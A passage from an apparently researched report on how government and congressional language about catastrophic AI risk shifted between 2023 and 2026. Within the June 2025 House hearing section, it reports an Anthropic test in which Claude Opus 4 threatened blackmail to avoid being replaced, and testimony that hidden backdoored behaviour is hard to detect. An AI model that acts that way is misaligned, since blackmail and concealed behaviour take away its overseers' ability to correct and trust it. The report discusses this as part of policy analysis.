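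*Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) combined software with human reading of policy documents and news articles to study how discussion of risk shifted around the spread of ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act. It found an emphasis on cybersecurity, education, the unequal distribution of computing power between regions, and risks that occur at scale, which are close to the AI Act's idea of systemic risk. The concern about computing power could belong to the language of inequality or of competition, since a region that lacks it is both disadvantaged and behind in the race. Neither team reported that severe risk had dropped out of EU policy, but neither measured catastrophic-risk language separately, so both could have missed a small decline.

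### China

China published its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, calling for international cooperation, a larger voice for developing countries and AI that remains under human control. In July 2025, three days after Trump's plan appeared, it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Davutoğlu's *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* finds dominance and deregulation in that month's American text, and shared standards, ethical safeguards and a role for the United Nations in the Chinese one.

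Davutoğlu's article is a short opinion piece without counts, and she calls the 2025 plan by the name of the 2023 initiative. It supports the view that China had not adopted openly competitive language in its international texts. She doubts that this reflects generosity and thinks Beijing wants to write the rules for others and win approval for its own state-led model. A government trying to attract partners has a reason to write about cooperation, whatever it tells its own companies.

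China's domestic AI safety documents do not seem to have softened either. A revised national framework for AI safety governance, published in September 2025, added preventing loss of control to its principles. The summit declarations, several of which China signed, changed in the opposite direction. One framework does not establish a trend, but it makes it hard to argue that every major government stopped writing about extreme risk in 2025.

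Other countries also turned towards innovation. Kraus mentions a Japanese law to promote the development and use of AI, and a South Korean one that some commentators found far friendlier to innovation than the AI Act. Neither example comes with an earlier text of the same kind for comparison, so they show what these governments emphasised in 2025 but not how much their emphasis had changed.

### Does "safety" mean the same thing in each place?

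Comparing governments' statements means assuming that they use the same words for the same things. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tested this by looking at which words appear with "safety". They collected laws, orders and strategies from the EU, the United States and China dated 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, Biden's order and China's 2023 initiative. For the Chinese texts they used *anquan*, which means both safety and security.

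Their software moved a window of 15 words through the texts. Two words were associated if they shared a window more often than chance would predict. The measure is normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI, whose standard formula is

NPMI(x, y) = ln[ p(x, y) ÷ ( p(x) · p(y) ) ] ÷ ( −ln p(x, y) )

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, p(y) is the same for y, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both. The result is 0 if the two words appear together as often as expected by chance, 1 if they only appear together, and −1 if they never appear together.

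"Safety" was most closely associated with "health" in the EU texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product that must not injure people, the United States as a system that must work reliably, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. If they are right, the governments that all endorsed "safety" in 2023 may have agreed on less than they appeared to.

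The published figures can be used to check how much text each result is based on. The study's column headings do not match the numbers beneath them, but the arrangement below reproduces the published scores. The totals in the second row were calculated for this report by working backwards from those scores.

| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest neighbour of "safety" | health | robustness | stability |
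| Windows in total | about 7,450 | about 2,010 | about 6,200 |
| Windows with "safety" | 1,626 | 280 | 2,294 |
| Windows with the neighbour | 975 | 15 | 135 |
| Windows with both | 715 | 14 | 128 |
| NPMI | 0.517 | 0.383 | 0.242 |

In the EU texts, "safety" and "health" appear together in 715 windows, 3.36 times the roughly 213 expected by chance. The natural logarithm of 3.36 is about 1.21. Dividing that by 2.34, the value of −ln p(x, y), gives 0.517.

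The main American finding probably rests on one or two sentences. A word used once, away from the beginning or end of a text, falls into exactly 15 sliding windows. "Robustness" falls into 15 windows in the entire American collection and shares 14 of them with "safety", as it would if it appeared only once, right next to "safety". "Reliability", in second place, also falls into 15 windows and shares 12 of them with "safety". NPMI is prone to this problem because a rare word scores highly if its only use is near the word being studied.

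"Harm" scores lower in the American texts, at 0.18, but has far more evidence behind it. It appears in 657 windows and shares 147 of them with "safety". An account of American policy that started from "harm" would sound much less like engineering than Guo and Zhang's. The European result is far more secure, because it takes at least 65 uses of "health" to produce 975 windows. The result for "stability" rests on at least nine uses, nearly all of them close to *anquan*, which is modest evidence but stronger than a single use.

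The American total is also surprisingly small. About 2,000 windows correspond to about 2,000 words after cleaning, but Biden's order alone has ten times as many words. Removing words such as "the" and "of" would not explain the difference. Either the collection contains only extracts or the software discarded most of the vocabulary, so the American network describes a small part of American policy.

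Even with more text, the study could not show whether the meaning of "safety" changed, because Guo and Zhang pooled all three years. For the United States, those years cover both the president who issued Executive Order 14110 and the one who revoked it. Splitting the American texts at January 2025 and repeating the analysis would show whether "safety" had moved away from "harm" and closer to "security".

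## What happened to risk language in the US Congress?

The trend in Congress is less clear than in the two presidents' orders. Its most famous AI hearing of 2023 was about regulation, and when OpenAI's chief executive returned to testify two years later, the hearing was about winning the AI race. But at a June 2025 hearing on competition with China, members of both parties asked about AI systems escaping human control, in plainer words than any summit declaration contains. There appears to be no count of catastrophic-risk language across all the AI hearings of 2023 to 2025, so nobody knows whether it rose or fell overall.

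### Sam Altman in 2023 and 2025

Altman testified to the Senate on 16 May 2023 and did not appear before Congress again until 8 May 2025. The two hearings can be compared because he testified at both, although the committee, the chair's party and the subject all changed. In the table, the 2023 hearing's title and witnesses come from Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, and the 2025 witnesses come from the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025).

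| | 16 May 2023 | 8 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law | Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Chair | Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | Ted Cruz, Republican |
| Title | Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence | Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation |
| Witnesses | Altman; Christina Montgomery of IBM; Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor | Altman; Lisa Su of AMD; Michael Intrator of CoreWeave; Brad Smith of Microsoft |
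| Altman on danger | The industry could "cause significant harm to the world" | AGI will "create new risk areas" |
| Altman on government | Proposed a US or global agency for AI | Did not think federal standards were needed |

Altman's 2023 warning was serious but vague. Besides his remark about significant harm, Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI* (2023) quotes him saying that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Neither remark contains a term from the catastrophic-risk list.

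This testimony differs in content from the extinction statement Altman signed two weeks later, on 30 May, though some accounts conflate the two. At the hearing he described harm without saying how large it might be and asked for government action, including the new agency, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). The statement he signed used the word "extinction" but asked for nothing specific.

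The senators who led the 2023 hearing began with ordinary harms. Blumenthal played an AI-generated imitation of his voice, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023), and his opening remarks were about the misuse of personal data, disinformation and inequality. The senior Republican, Josh Hawley, raised election integrity and companies' liability, according to the title of his office's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023). Senators from both parties, including Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham, discussed creating a national regulator.

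By 2025 Altman was asking for something else. His prepared statement, Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, is about 1,340 words long. A new hand count, under the same rules as for the summit texts, gives these results:

- no catastrophic-risk language
- "risk" once, "safe" once and "safety" not at all
- no form of "regulate" or "regulation"
- no mention of China
- "lead", "led" and "leadership" six times, leaving out "lead to"

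In his statement to senators, Altman gave the dangers of AI one paragraph of 42 words. He also said that AGI would be the most powerful tool ever created and that he expected it before the end of Donald Trump's presidency. Four of the statement's six uses of "lead" concern the United States. The other two are a claim that OpenAI leads its industry in transparency and a compliment to the committee.

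The zero count for China is misleading because Altman clearly referred to the country without naming it. He wanted an "American-led version of AI" to prevail over "an authoritarian one", and Fortune (2025) described the hearing as being about winning the race against China.

These counts come from a single text, so they don't measure a decline since 2023. People remember the 2023 hearing for Altman's spoken testimony, which is not directly comparable to a prepared statement. His position on government is better evidence of a change. In 2023 he proposed a new agency. In 2025, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee, asked the four executives whether they needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help develop voluntary standards. The other three said yes, but Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce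 Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). Fortune reported that he also warned against ill-considered regulation slowing down American AI. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the hearing a notable shift in posture for Altman and some other industry leaders.

The change of subject accounts for some of this, since a committee that asks about competitiveness will mostly hear about it. The choice of witnesses also matters, because the 2023 panel included an academic while the 2025 panel had only executives. Cantwell, a Democrat, also took up the competitiveness theme. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*, she asks for policies that ensure "our open AI standard wins the day".

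### Six hearings on oversight

The 2023 hearing was the first of six that Blumenthal's subcommittee held on the oversight of AI. Across the six, 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach (2026) analysed all of them in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. She sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then coded the testimony by hand, grouping passages of about three lines into themes that emerged from her reading. As she worked, she wrote memos about what shared understandings of AI arose in the hearings.

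Leach found three ideas that industry witnesses often put forward and senators took up. The first was that AI will bring tremendous benefits. She shows senators repeating such claims without their qualifications. Altman said OpenAI's systems might one day help cure cancer but could not yet. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

Another shared idea was that nobody could stop AI. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia and the Democratic senator Cory Booker both compared it to a genie out of its bottle. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he dismissed the proposed pause in development because companies were in a "gold rush". His remarks help explain how a senator could be alarmed about AI without trying to slow it down.

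Leach calls the remaining idea "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies build technology that carries American values and that the country must stay ahead. Dally wanted to preserve "the U.S. lead". Competition with China had already come up at the first hearing, in May 2023, which later accounts treat as the high point of concern about safety. The Democrat Chris Coons worried there that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open societies.

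Leach studied how industry shapes what legislators believe. She was not measuring catastrophic-risk language, and her choice of quotations can hide it. All three witnesses at the second hearing, Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the extinction statement, but the passage she quotes from Russell is his estimate that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. She regards talk of future benefits as a distraction from present harms such as scams and pollution. Someone who read the same 15 hours looking for warnings would probably have produced a different list of themes.

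She also coded the testimony alone, so agreement between coders cannot be measured. The study contains no word counts. It ends in 2024, so it cannot show a change between that Congress and the next.

Its claim that witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" is also weaker than it looks. Leach writes that ten of 16 participants were industry representatives, but her own table lists 21 participants. Eight of them have only a technology-industry label. Marcus and Bengio, whom she labels as both academic and industry, bring the total to ten, just under half. Three more witnesses, who had worked in the industry or in AI ethics, bring it to 13, but one of them is a former OpenAI employee who testified at a hearing called "Insiders' Perspectives" and did not obviously represent the company. Industry was the largest single group, which makes her argument about influence plausible,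 but other witnesses came from outside it.

### A hearing on China that turned to loss of control

On 25 June 2025, the House select committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Judging by its title, the hearing was about competition. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, opened by comparing AI to the space race and describing a new Cold War.

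The full transcript of *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), from the House Select Committee on the CCP, contains roughly 15,000 words of speech. In a new hand count, "race" appears more than 40 times and catastrophic-risk language six times, or about 0.4 times per 1,000 words. Three of those six uses came from Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now lobbies on AI policy, and three from Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii. She called superintelligence one of the largest "existential threats" and asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with.

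The count misses three other members who raised the same danger in their own words:

- Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, showed a clip from the film *The Matrix* and described a "rogue AI army" that had broken loose from human control. He said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it is safe", and announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act.
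- Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry about an AI that had resorted to blackmail to avoid being turned off.
- Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, expected AI systems to start doing their own research and development, sometimes in ways "that we can't control". He asked the witnesses where the red line was.

Dunn was referring to an experiment by Anthropic. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, said its researchers had asked the model Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said the situation was extreme and nobody had seen such behaviour in the real world. He told Dunn not to worry, because companies do this research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese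 model could act one way for six months and then another. Clark said developers could hide such behaviour in a model and it was very hard to find, to which Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

Beall answered Moran's question about the red line. He put it at the point where an AGI-level system could build its own successors.

Including milder words such as "risk" would not have fixed the count. "Risk" occurs about 30 times, but often in connection with smuggled chips, foreign data centres or lost jobs. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, used it to express a fear of too much caution, asking "how substantial is the risk" that getting safety right would stop the country from winning. A program that treated every "risk" as concern about AI would have counted his question as a warning.

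The transcript also shows that a speaker can both worry about AI and want to win. Clark told the committee that America could win the race, but that winning was "necessary, but not sufficient" because the country also had to get safety right. He then cited the danger as a reason to compete, saying that Americans could manage a model's tendency to blackmail at home, "but we can't manage this in China".

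Beall described two races. The first was with China for commercial and military advantage, and he wanted America to dominate it. The second, which he described as "humanity against time", was towards superintelligence. He asked Congress to set up a classified programme to test AI systems for loss of control, and to consider a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

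Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, took superintelligence seriously but did not mention that it might be dangerous to its makers. He said the first country to build it would probably become the superpower of the century, and he wanted the United States to pursue dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024, before Trump returned to office, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI.

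Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst and the third witness, thought people already talked too much about what might go wrong. He suspected that China was not discussing the risks in the same way. Three months later, China published a framework that included preventing loss of control among its principles, which suggests that he was mistaken about China.

Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that lawmakers had shown an awareness that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". The hearing transcript supports a more modest claim. Of the fourteen members who spoke, four, two from each party, raised AI acting beyond human control. Two of the three witnesses had introduced the subject before questions began, which made it easier to ask about. The other ten members focused on issues such as export controls, electricity and employment. The hearing also drew Transformer's attention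 because it was unusual, which makes it a poor guide to the rest of the year. Still, it shows that catastrophic-risk language had not vanished from Congress five months after Trump revoked Biden's order.

### The proposed ban on state AI laws

While the committee met, the Senate was considering a proposal from House Republicans to block most state and local AI regulation for ten years. Republicans had attached it to a large budget bill. The version that Transformer described that week would have denied states that kept regulating AI a share of a new $500 million broadband fund.

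Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican on the committee, described the debate as one between beating China and letting innovation thrive on one side and protecting consumers and keeping citizens safe on the other. He did not mention catastrophe in that description. Beall preferred federal rules that would override state rules. Clark agreed that a federal framework would be best but wanted states to be able to act if Congress did not, because he expected very powerful systems within about 18 months. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, compared AI with social media, which Congress was only beginning to regulate after 20 years, and thought national legislators could learn from the states.

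The Senate overwhelmingly rejected the ban that summer. Several Republicans had turned against it, and Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Rand Paul reportedly asked their leader to remove it. Appeals to the race with China therefore did not always win, even among Republicans. But the vote is weak evidence of how many senators feared loss of control, because a senator could also oppose the ban to protect children online or the powers of the states.

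### Two attempts to survey every member

Hearings cover only the members who sit on the relevant committees. In January 2026 an independent analyst tried to cover all of Congress by using language models, which cost a few hundred dollars. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o then scored how seriously the member took AGI, how worried they were about a danger to humanity, and how much competition with China drove their views.

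About 20 members of Congress took AGI seriously, and whether they did so did not depend on party. The search found no substantial statement on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Most members who talked about AI brought up China, regardless of party, though the most conservative were more likely to bring up only China.

The published list of members who took AGI seriously includes 11 Democrats or independents and ten Republicans. The analyst described ten of the 11 Democrats or independents as at least somewhat concerned about safety, but only four of the ten Republicans. The others mainly feared losing to China. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the House hearing, where members who agreed about the power of future AI drew different conclusions from it.

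The scores have several weaknesses. The analyst pooled statements from different years, so the scores can't show whether anyone's language changed. The quotations for Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda both come from the June 2025 hearing, so a single committee hearing supplied almost a tenth of the list. The evidence for Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, is a podcast from 2023. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, made the list for a quotation calling AI one of the most consequential technologies of the century, a belief that requires no knowledge of AGI.

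The analyst checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but only spot-checked the scores. Nobody coded a sample of members independently, so how closely GPT-4o agrees with a careful human reader is unknown. Each of the 151 blanks could mean that the member said nothing or that the search failed.

Anusha Mathur, an assistant editor at NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, did a similar exercise by hand later in 2026 and emphasised the division between the parties. She used public statements and bills to class 256 members as generally positive towards AI, generally critical or mixed. (Her party totals of 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents add up to 255.) Nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats were critical. In each party, fewer than 15 per cent held the opposite view.

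Mathur acknowledged that her method was subjective. She emailed every member to ask whether their label was right. A number of Democratic offices objected to "critical", and she moved about a dozen Democrats to the mixed group. Without those changes, almost 70 per cent of Democrats would have been labelled critical, about the same as the share of Republicans labelled positive. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to very positive. The published figures therefore partly reflect how members wanted to appear. Democrats seem to have been less comfortable being seen as opponents of AI than Republicans were being seen as its supporters.

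The two surveys are compatible because they measured different things. NOTUS measured attitudes to AI in general, and especially to regulating it. Its evidence of critical views included the privacy worries of Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. Other Democrats complained about the cost of data centres, chatbots that say dangerous things to children, and the concentration of wealth. A party could therefore become much more critical of AI without mentioning catastrophe. A Republican who wanted light regulation might also be one of the few members who had thought about AGI.

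The surveys' findings about China are consistent where they overlap. Keeping pace with China was a recurring theme among the Republicans in the NOTUS database, and some Democrats shared the concern.

NOTUS also offers the better evidence of change over time, although it relies on members' memories. In 2024 House leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, who produced a 253-page report with 85 recommendations. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, recalled that all 24 had endorsed the ideas. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said much of that cooperation later "ground to a halt", and blamed Trump's hands-off approach. Republicans who spoke to NOTUS described the same divide, saying Democrats wanted heavier regulation. The agreement that broke down was mainly about whether to regulate. The available accounts do not show that the two parties had ever shared a view on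 extinction or loss of control.

### Congress in 2026

On 16 April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Members had recently learned that Anthropic was restricting access to its model Mythos because the model appeared able to break into the systems of banks and government agencies. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), a news report on the meeting posted on the member's website, has a headline about fears of "destruction".

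Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that in this AI race "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, feared that Congress would fail to set rules and that in ten years "the house is on fire".

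Most of the other worries were more ordinary. Members asked about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, fake pornography, energy use, and a model that might refuse on moral grounds to let the armed forces take lethal action. Burlison was delighted by a company's automated factories and asked how districts could attract AI firms. The headline therefore overstates how much of the discussion was about catastrophe, just as the title of the June 2025 hearing understated it. Crane's question is still notable because a conservative Republican mentioned the race and the danger in the same sentence, without using any term from the catastrophic-risk list.

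The roundtable also shows how hard it is to classify members by what they say on one occasion. Dave Min, a California Democrat, told the roundtable that if Congress did not start thinking about the challenges of AI, "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". NOTUS first labelled him critical because of that remark, then moved him to the mixed group after he sent a statement that praised AI's "tremendous innovation" and raised concerns about safety and jobs.

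Members of Congress proposed conflicting bills on AI. According to NOTUS, one Republican and one Democrat in the House introduced a bill that would set some national safety guidelines for AI and stop states from regulating its developers, a bargain close to the one Beall had recommended a year earlier. The GUARDRAILS Act would instead preserve the states' rules. Bernie Sanders sponsored a moratorium on data centres. Trump issued an executive order that added some oversight of AI companies, although NOTUS judged that he still generally opposed strict regulation.

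The AI laws Congress had passed by then mostly dealt with narrower harms. The most prominent, the Take It Down Act, prohibits publishing intimate images without consent, including those made by AI. It passed by 409 votes to 2. Members of both parties could evidently agree on a harm with an identifiable victim, but it was harder to write a bill about a danger that some regarded as the end of humanity and others as a distraction from China.

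### How someone could count all the hearings

A full count would start with a list of every hearing from 2023 to 2025 in which AI was a main subject, even if the title didn't mention it. The list needs a mechanical rule for inclusion, such as a minimum frequency of the phrase "artificial intelligence", because choosing hearings by topic would again risk picking texts that fit the story.

For three of the six hearings that Leach studied, she lists an unofficial transcript from the website Tech Policy Press. Hendrix, who published one such transcript of the 2023 hearing, tells readers to check quotations against the video. Written statements should be counted separately from speech, and members separately from witnesses. In the House hearing of June 2025, half of the catastrophic-risk language came from one witness, so the choice of a single witness can double a hearing's count.

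A single yearly rate of risk terms per 1,000 words would also mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress held ten AI hearings in 2023, each with 15,000 words and six listed terms. In 2025 it held ten identical hearings and another 20 of the same length on chips and electricity, in which nobody mentioned catastrophe. The rate would fall from 0.4 to 0.13, even though members had heard as many warnings as before. Counting the hearings with at least one warning, and the members who gave one, would show that warnings had not declined.

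Listed words cluster in particular hearings, so a statistical test should compare whole hearings. A researcher could use Koplenig's permutation test, shuffling each committee's hearings between the two years. If a committee held four hearings in each year, they can be split between the years in 70 ways, far more than the summits allow. Comparing only members who spoke in both years would remove the effect of elections and new committee assignments.

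Finally, somebody would have to read a sample, because the word list misses some speakers. At the House hearing in June 2025, Beall, Clark, Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Moran and Tokuda all described AI acting against or beyond human control, but the list found only Beall and Tokuda. If it missed speakers at a different rate in 2023, the count would show a rise or fall caused entirely by how people phrased their fears.

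## Did leaders change their wording, or did the leaders change?

Both happened. By February 2025, new people spoke for the American and British governments, and they spoke about AI differently from their predecessors. Ursula von der Leyen was still president of the European Commission, but her wording had changed. In September 2023 she quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament. In Paris in February 2025, she described a race in which Europe could still take the lead, and did not use the word "risk".

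Two common explanations for the shift are Donald Trump's return to office and the release of a powerful Chinese model, DeepSeek R1. Both happened in January 2025, so neither can explain changes that were already visible in 2023 and 2024.

### Three speeches from the autumn of 2023

Von der Leyen read the whole extinction statement to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023 (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). Sunak quoted the same 22 words in London six weeks later (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). Neither used the word "extinction" outside the quotation, so both could raise the subject while attributing the claim to the experts who had signed the statement.

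Von der Leyen mentioned "very real threats" when introducing the quotation, then moved on to other subjects. Her "number one priority" was for AI to develop in a "human-centric, transparent and responsible way", a much milder aim than preventing extinction. She promoted the AI Act as a "pro-innovation" law, proposed an international panel on AI like the one on climate change, and offered start-ups time on Europe's public supercomputers.

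Sunak went further in his own speech, warning that "humanity could lose control of AI completely". But he placed this among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", told people not to lose sleep over it, and added that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that leaders should still act, through testing and research, because the consequences would be very serious and the developers themselves were giving the warning. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate" because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He also expected a reputation for safe AI to attract jobs and investment, and spent about a quarter of the speech on AI's economic and scientific benefits.

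Vice President Harris spoke at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She said people often described huge cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons as "existential threats", and agreed that they could endanger "the very existence of humanity". She also applied the word to harms that were already happening. If a faulty algorithm removes an old man from his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman threatened with fake explicit photographs, a father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy flooded with disinformation.

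In her speech, Harris deliberately defined AI safety broadly. A White House official's background note, reproduced by The American Presidency Project (2023), lists defining it to cover the "full spectrum of risk" as one of the speech's goals. The note mentions "potentially catastrophic risks", but Harris did not use the word "catastrophic" in the speech.

The vice president accepted the extreme danger and wanted governments to take other dangers equally seriously. But her definition of "AI safety" was a political liability because it covered discrimination and misinformation as well as biological weapons. Republicans who saw "safety" as a cover for left-wing social policy could cite it as evidence. Whether her speech influenced them is unknown.

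The table gives new hand counts under the same rules as before, with rates per 1,000 words in brackets. For von der Leyen's 2023 address, the counts cover only the passage on AI, since most of the address was about other subjects. "Leading" counts only where the speaker wants a country or continent to be ahead, which excludes "leading AI experts" and "business leaders". The counts also exclude Sunak's phrase "the risks of political failure".

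| | Von der Leyen, September 2023 | Sunak, October 2023 | Harris, November 2023 | Von der Leyen, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | about 500 | about 2,170 | about 1,740 | about 1,100 |
| Catastrophic-risk language | 1 (2.0) | 2 (0.9) | 1 (0.6) | 0 |
| Risk | 3 (6.0) | 15 (6.9) | 1 (0.6) | 0 |
| Safe, safety | 2 (4.0) | 14 (6.5) | 10 (5.7) | 6 (5.5) |
| Race | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 (3.6) |
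| All competition language | 2 (4.0) | 4 (1.8) | 0 | 10 (9.1) |

Harris's remarks show how much a count depends on the word list. She said "risk" once, "threat" or "threats" eight times, and "existential" six times, though five of those six uses were about present harms. Counting every "existential" would make her seem the most alarmed of the three speakers, but counting only "risk" would make her seem the least.

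### The same person at two dates

Von der Leyen drew different conclusions from a similar premise in 2023 and 2025. In 2023 she said AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected, which left "a narrowing window of opportunity to guide this technology responsibly". In Paris in 2025, she said some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year, and concluded that Europe had to decide where it wanted AI to take it and then accelerate (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*).

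She credited the earlier summits with building "a shared consensus that AI will be safe", as if that work were largely finished. Then she turned to "the global race for AI", in which leadership was "still up for grabs". She announced €50 billion on top of the €150 billion that companies and investors had pledged.

The counts are too small to prove much. Competition language was about 2.3 times as frequent in 2025, but the rough 95 per cent interval runs from 0.5 to 10. The disappearance of "risk" looks more convincing, although two of its three uses in 2023 were in the quoted statement. "Safety" did not decline. Von der Leyen defended the AI Act as a single set of safety rules for 450 million people and said safety was "in the interest of business". She then promised to cut red tape.

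Her interest in competition was not new either. Elsewhere in the 2023 address, she called it an economic and security imperative to preserve "a European edge on critical and emerging technologies", and asked for money to support several of them, including AI. She also announced that she had asked Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, for a report on European competitiveness. By 2025 she was making this economic argument in a speech about AI. Some of the change may be due to the audience, because she was now addressing entrepreneurs and investors instead of a parliament that was finishing a law on AI.

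Emmanuel Macron is a less clear case. According to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), a report from the Atlantic Council think tank, he told the Paris audience that Europe would "simplify" its rules and had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". His government had already opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, so rather than changing direction, he may only have become more open about a position France had held for over a year.

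Sunak's speeches shifted towards risk within a few months, against the overall decline. Opening an industry event on 12 June, less than two weeks after the extinction statement appeared, he said he wanted Britain to act quickly to remain one of the world's tech capitals and to go further (Sunak, 2023, *PM London Tech Week speech*). By October he said that the "easy speech" would be about opportunities and the right one was about fears. The change between a Sunak speech from 2023 and a Starmer speech from 2025 could therefore look large or small, depending on which Sunak speech an analyst chose.

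Harris's wording barely changed. In *Press Call by Vice President Harris on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she repeated almost word for word her earlier sentence about a "moral, ethical, and societal duty" to protect the public from harm.

### New people in the same offices

JD Vance succeeded Harris as vice president, so their summit speeches are natural to compare. In *Remarks* (2025), Vance told the Paris audience that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that such conferences were often "too risk averse". The Journal quotes his best-known line, that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

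In the rest of the speech, Vance (2025, *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*) promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to stop hostile states from gaining capabilities that threatened Americans. He also compared AI to a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, which could be dangerous or useful depending on who held it. Near the end, he conceded that safety concerns would not all disappear. He still acknowledged danger, but he located it mainly in foreign governments and censorship and did not suggest that an AI system might escape its makers' control.

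Both vice presidents distrusted large AI companies, but for opposite reasons. Harris warned that without regulation, some technology companies would put profit ahead of public safety. Vance warned that established companies that ask for safety regulation may want protection from smaller rivals.

American officials' language had begun to change before Vance took office. In October 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the new National Security Memorandum at the National Defense University. He wanted the United States to adopt AI for national security faster than its rivals, and argued that clear safety rules would help agencies move quickly. Sullivan and Harris served in the same administration, but his office and audience were more concerned with rivals than hers were, so the difference in their language is not good evidence that the administration had changed its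 mind.

In Britain, the change of prime minister altered the emphasis much more than the approach to legislation. Keir Starmer's speech launching the AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025 presented AI mainly as a source of growth and better public services, whereas Sunak had begun with its dangers. But Starmer also wanted to test and understand AI before regulating it, which was close to Sunak's position.

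Trump presented his AI Action Plan in July 2025 at a Washington event called "Winning the AI Race", where he declared that America had started the race and would win it. He had been president since January, so the speech is little evidence of a second change in Washington. It mainly confirms the goal of dominance in his January order.

### Separating changed wording from changed speakers

When average wording changes, some of the change may come from the same people speaking differently, and some from different people doing more of the speaking. The second part is the composition effect. If each group's share of all the words and its rate of catastrophic-risk language are known at both dates, a formula separates the two parts:

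change = Σ(average share × change in rate) + Σ(average rate × change in share)

Σ means adding up the results for all groups, and each average is halfway between the values at the two dates. Demographers use the same method to find out whether a country's death rate rose because people became less healthy or because the population aged.

Suppose two parties make all the official speeches about AI (the numbers here are invented). The share made by Party A, the more worried of the two, falls from 60% to 30%. Both parties also use less catastrophic-risk language than before.

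| | Share of speech | Rate per 1,000 words | Effect of changed wording | Effect of changed speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 0.6 to 0.3 | 10 to 8 | 0.45 × (−2) = −0.90 | 9 × (−0.3) = −2.70 |
| Party B | 0.4 to 0.7 | 4 to 3 | 0.55 × (−1) = −0.55 | 3.5 × 0.3 = +1.05 |
| Total | | 7.6 to 4.5 | −1.45 | −1.65 |

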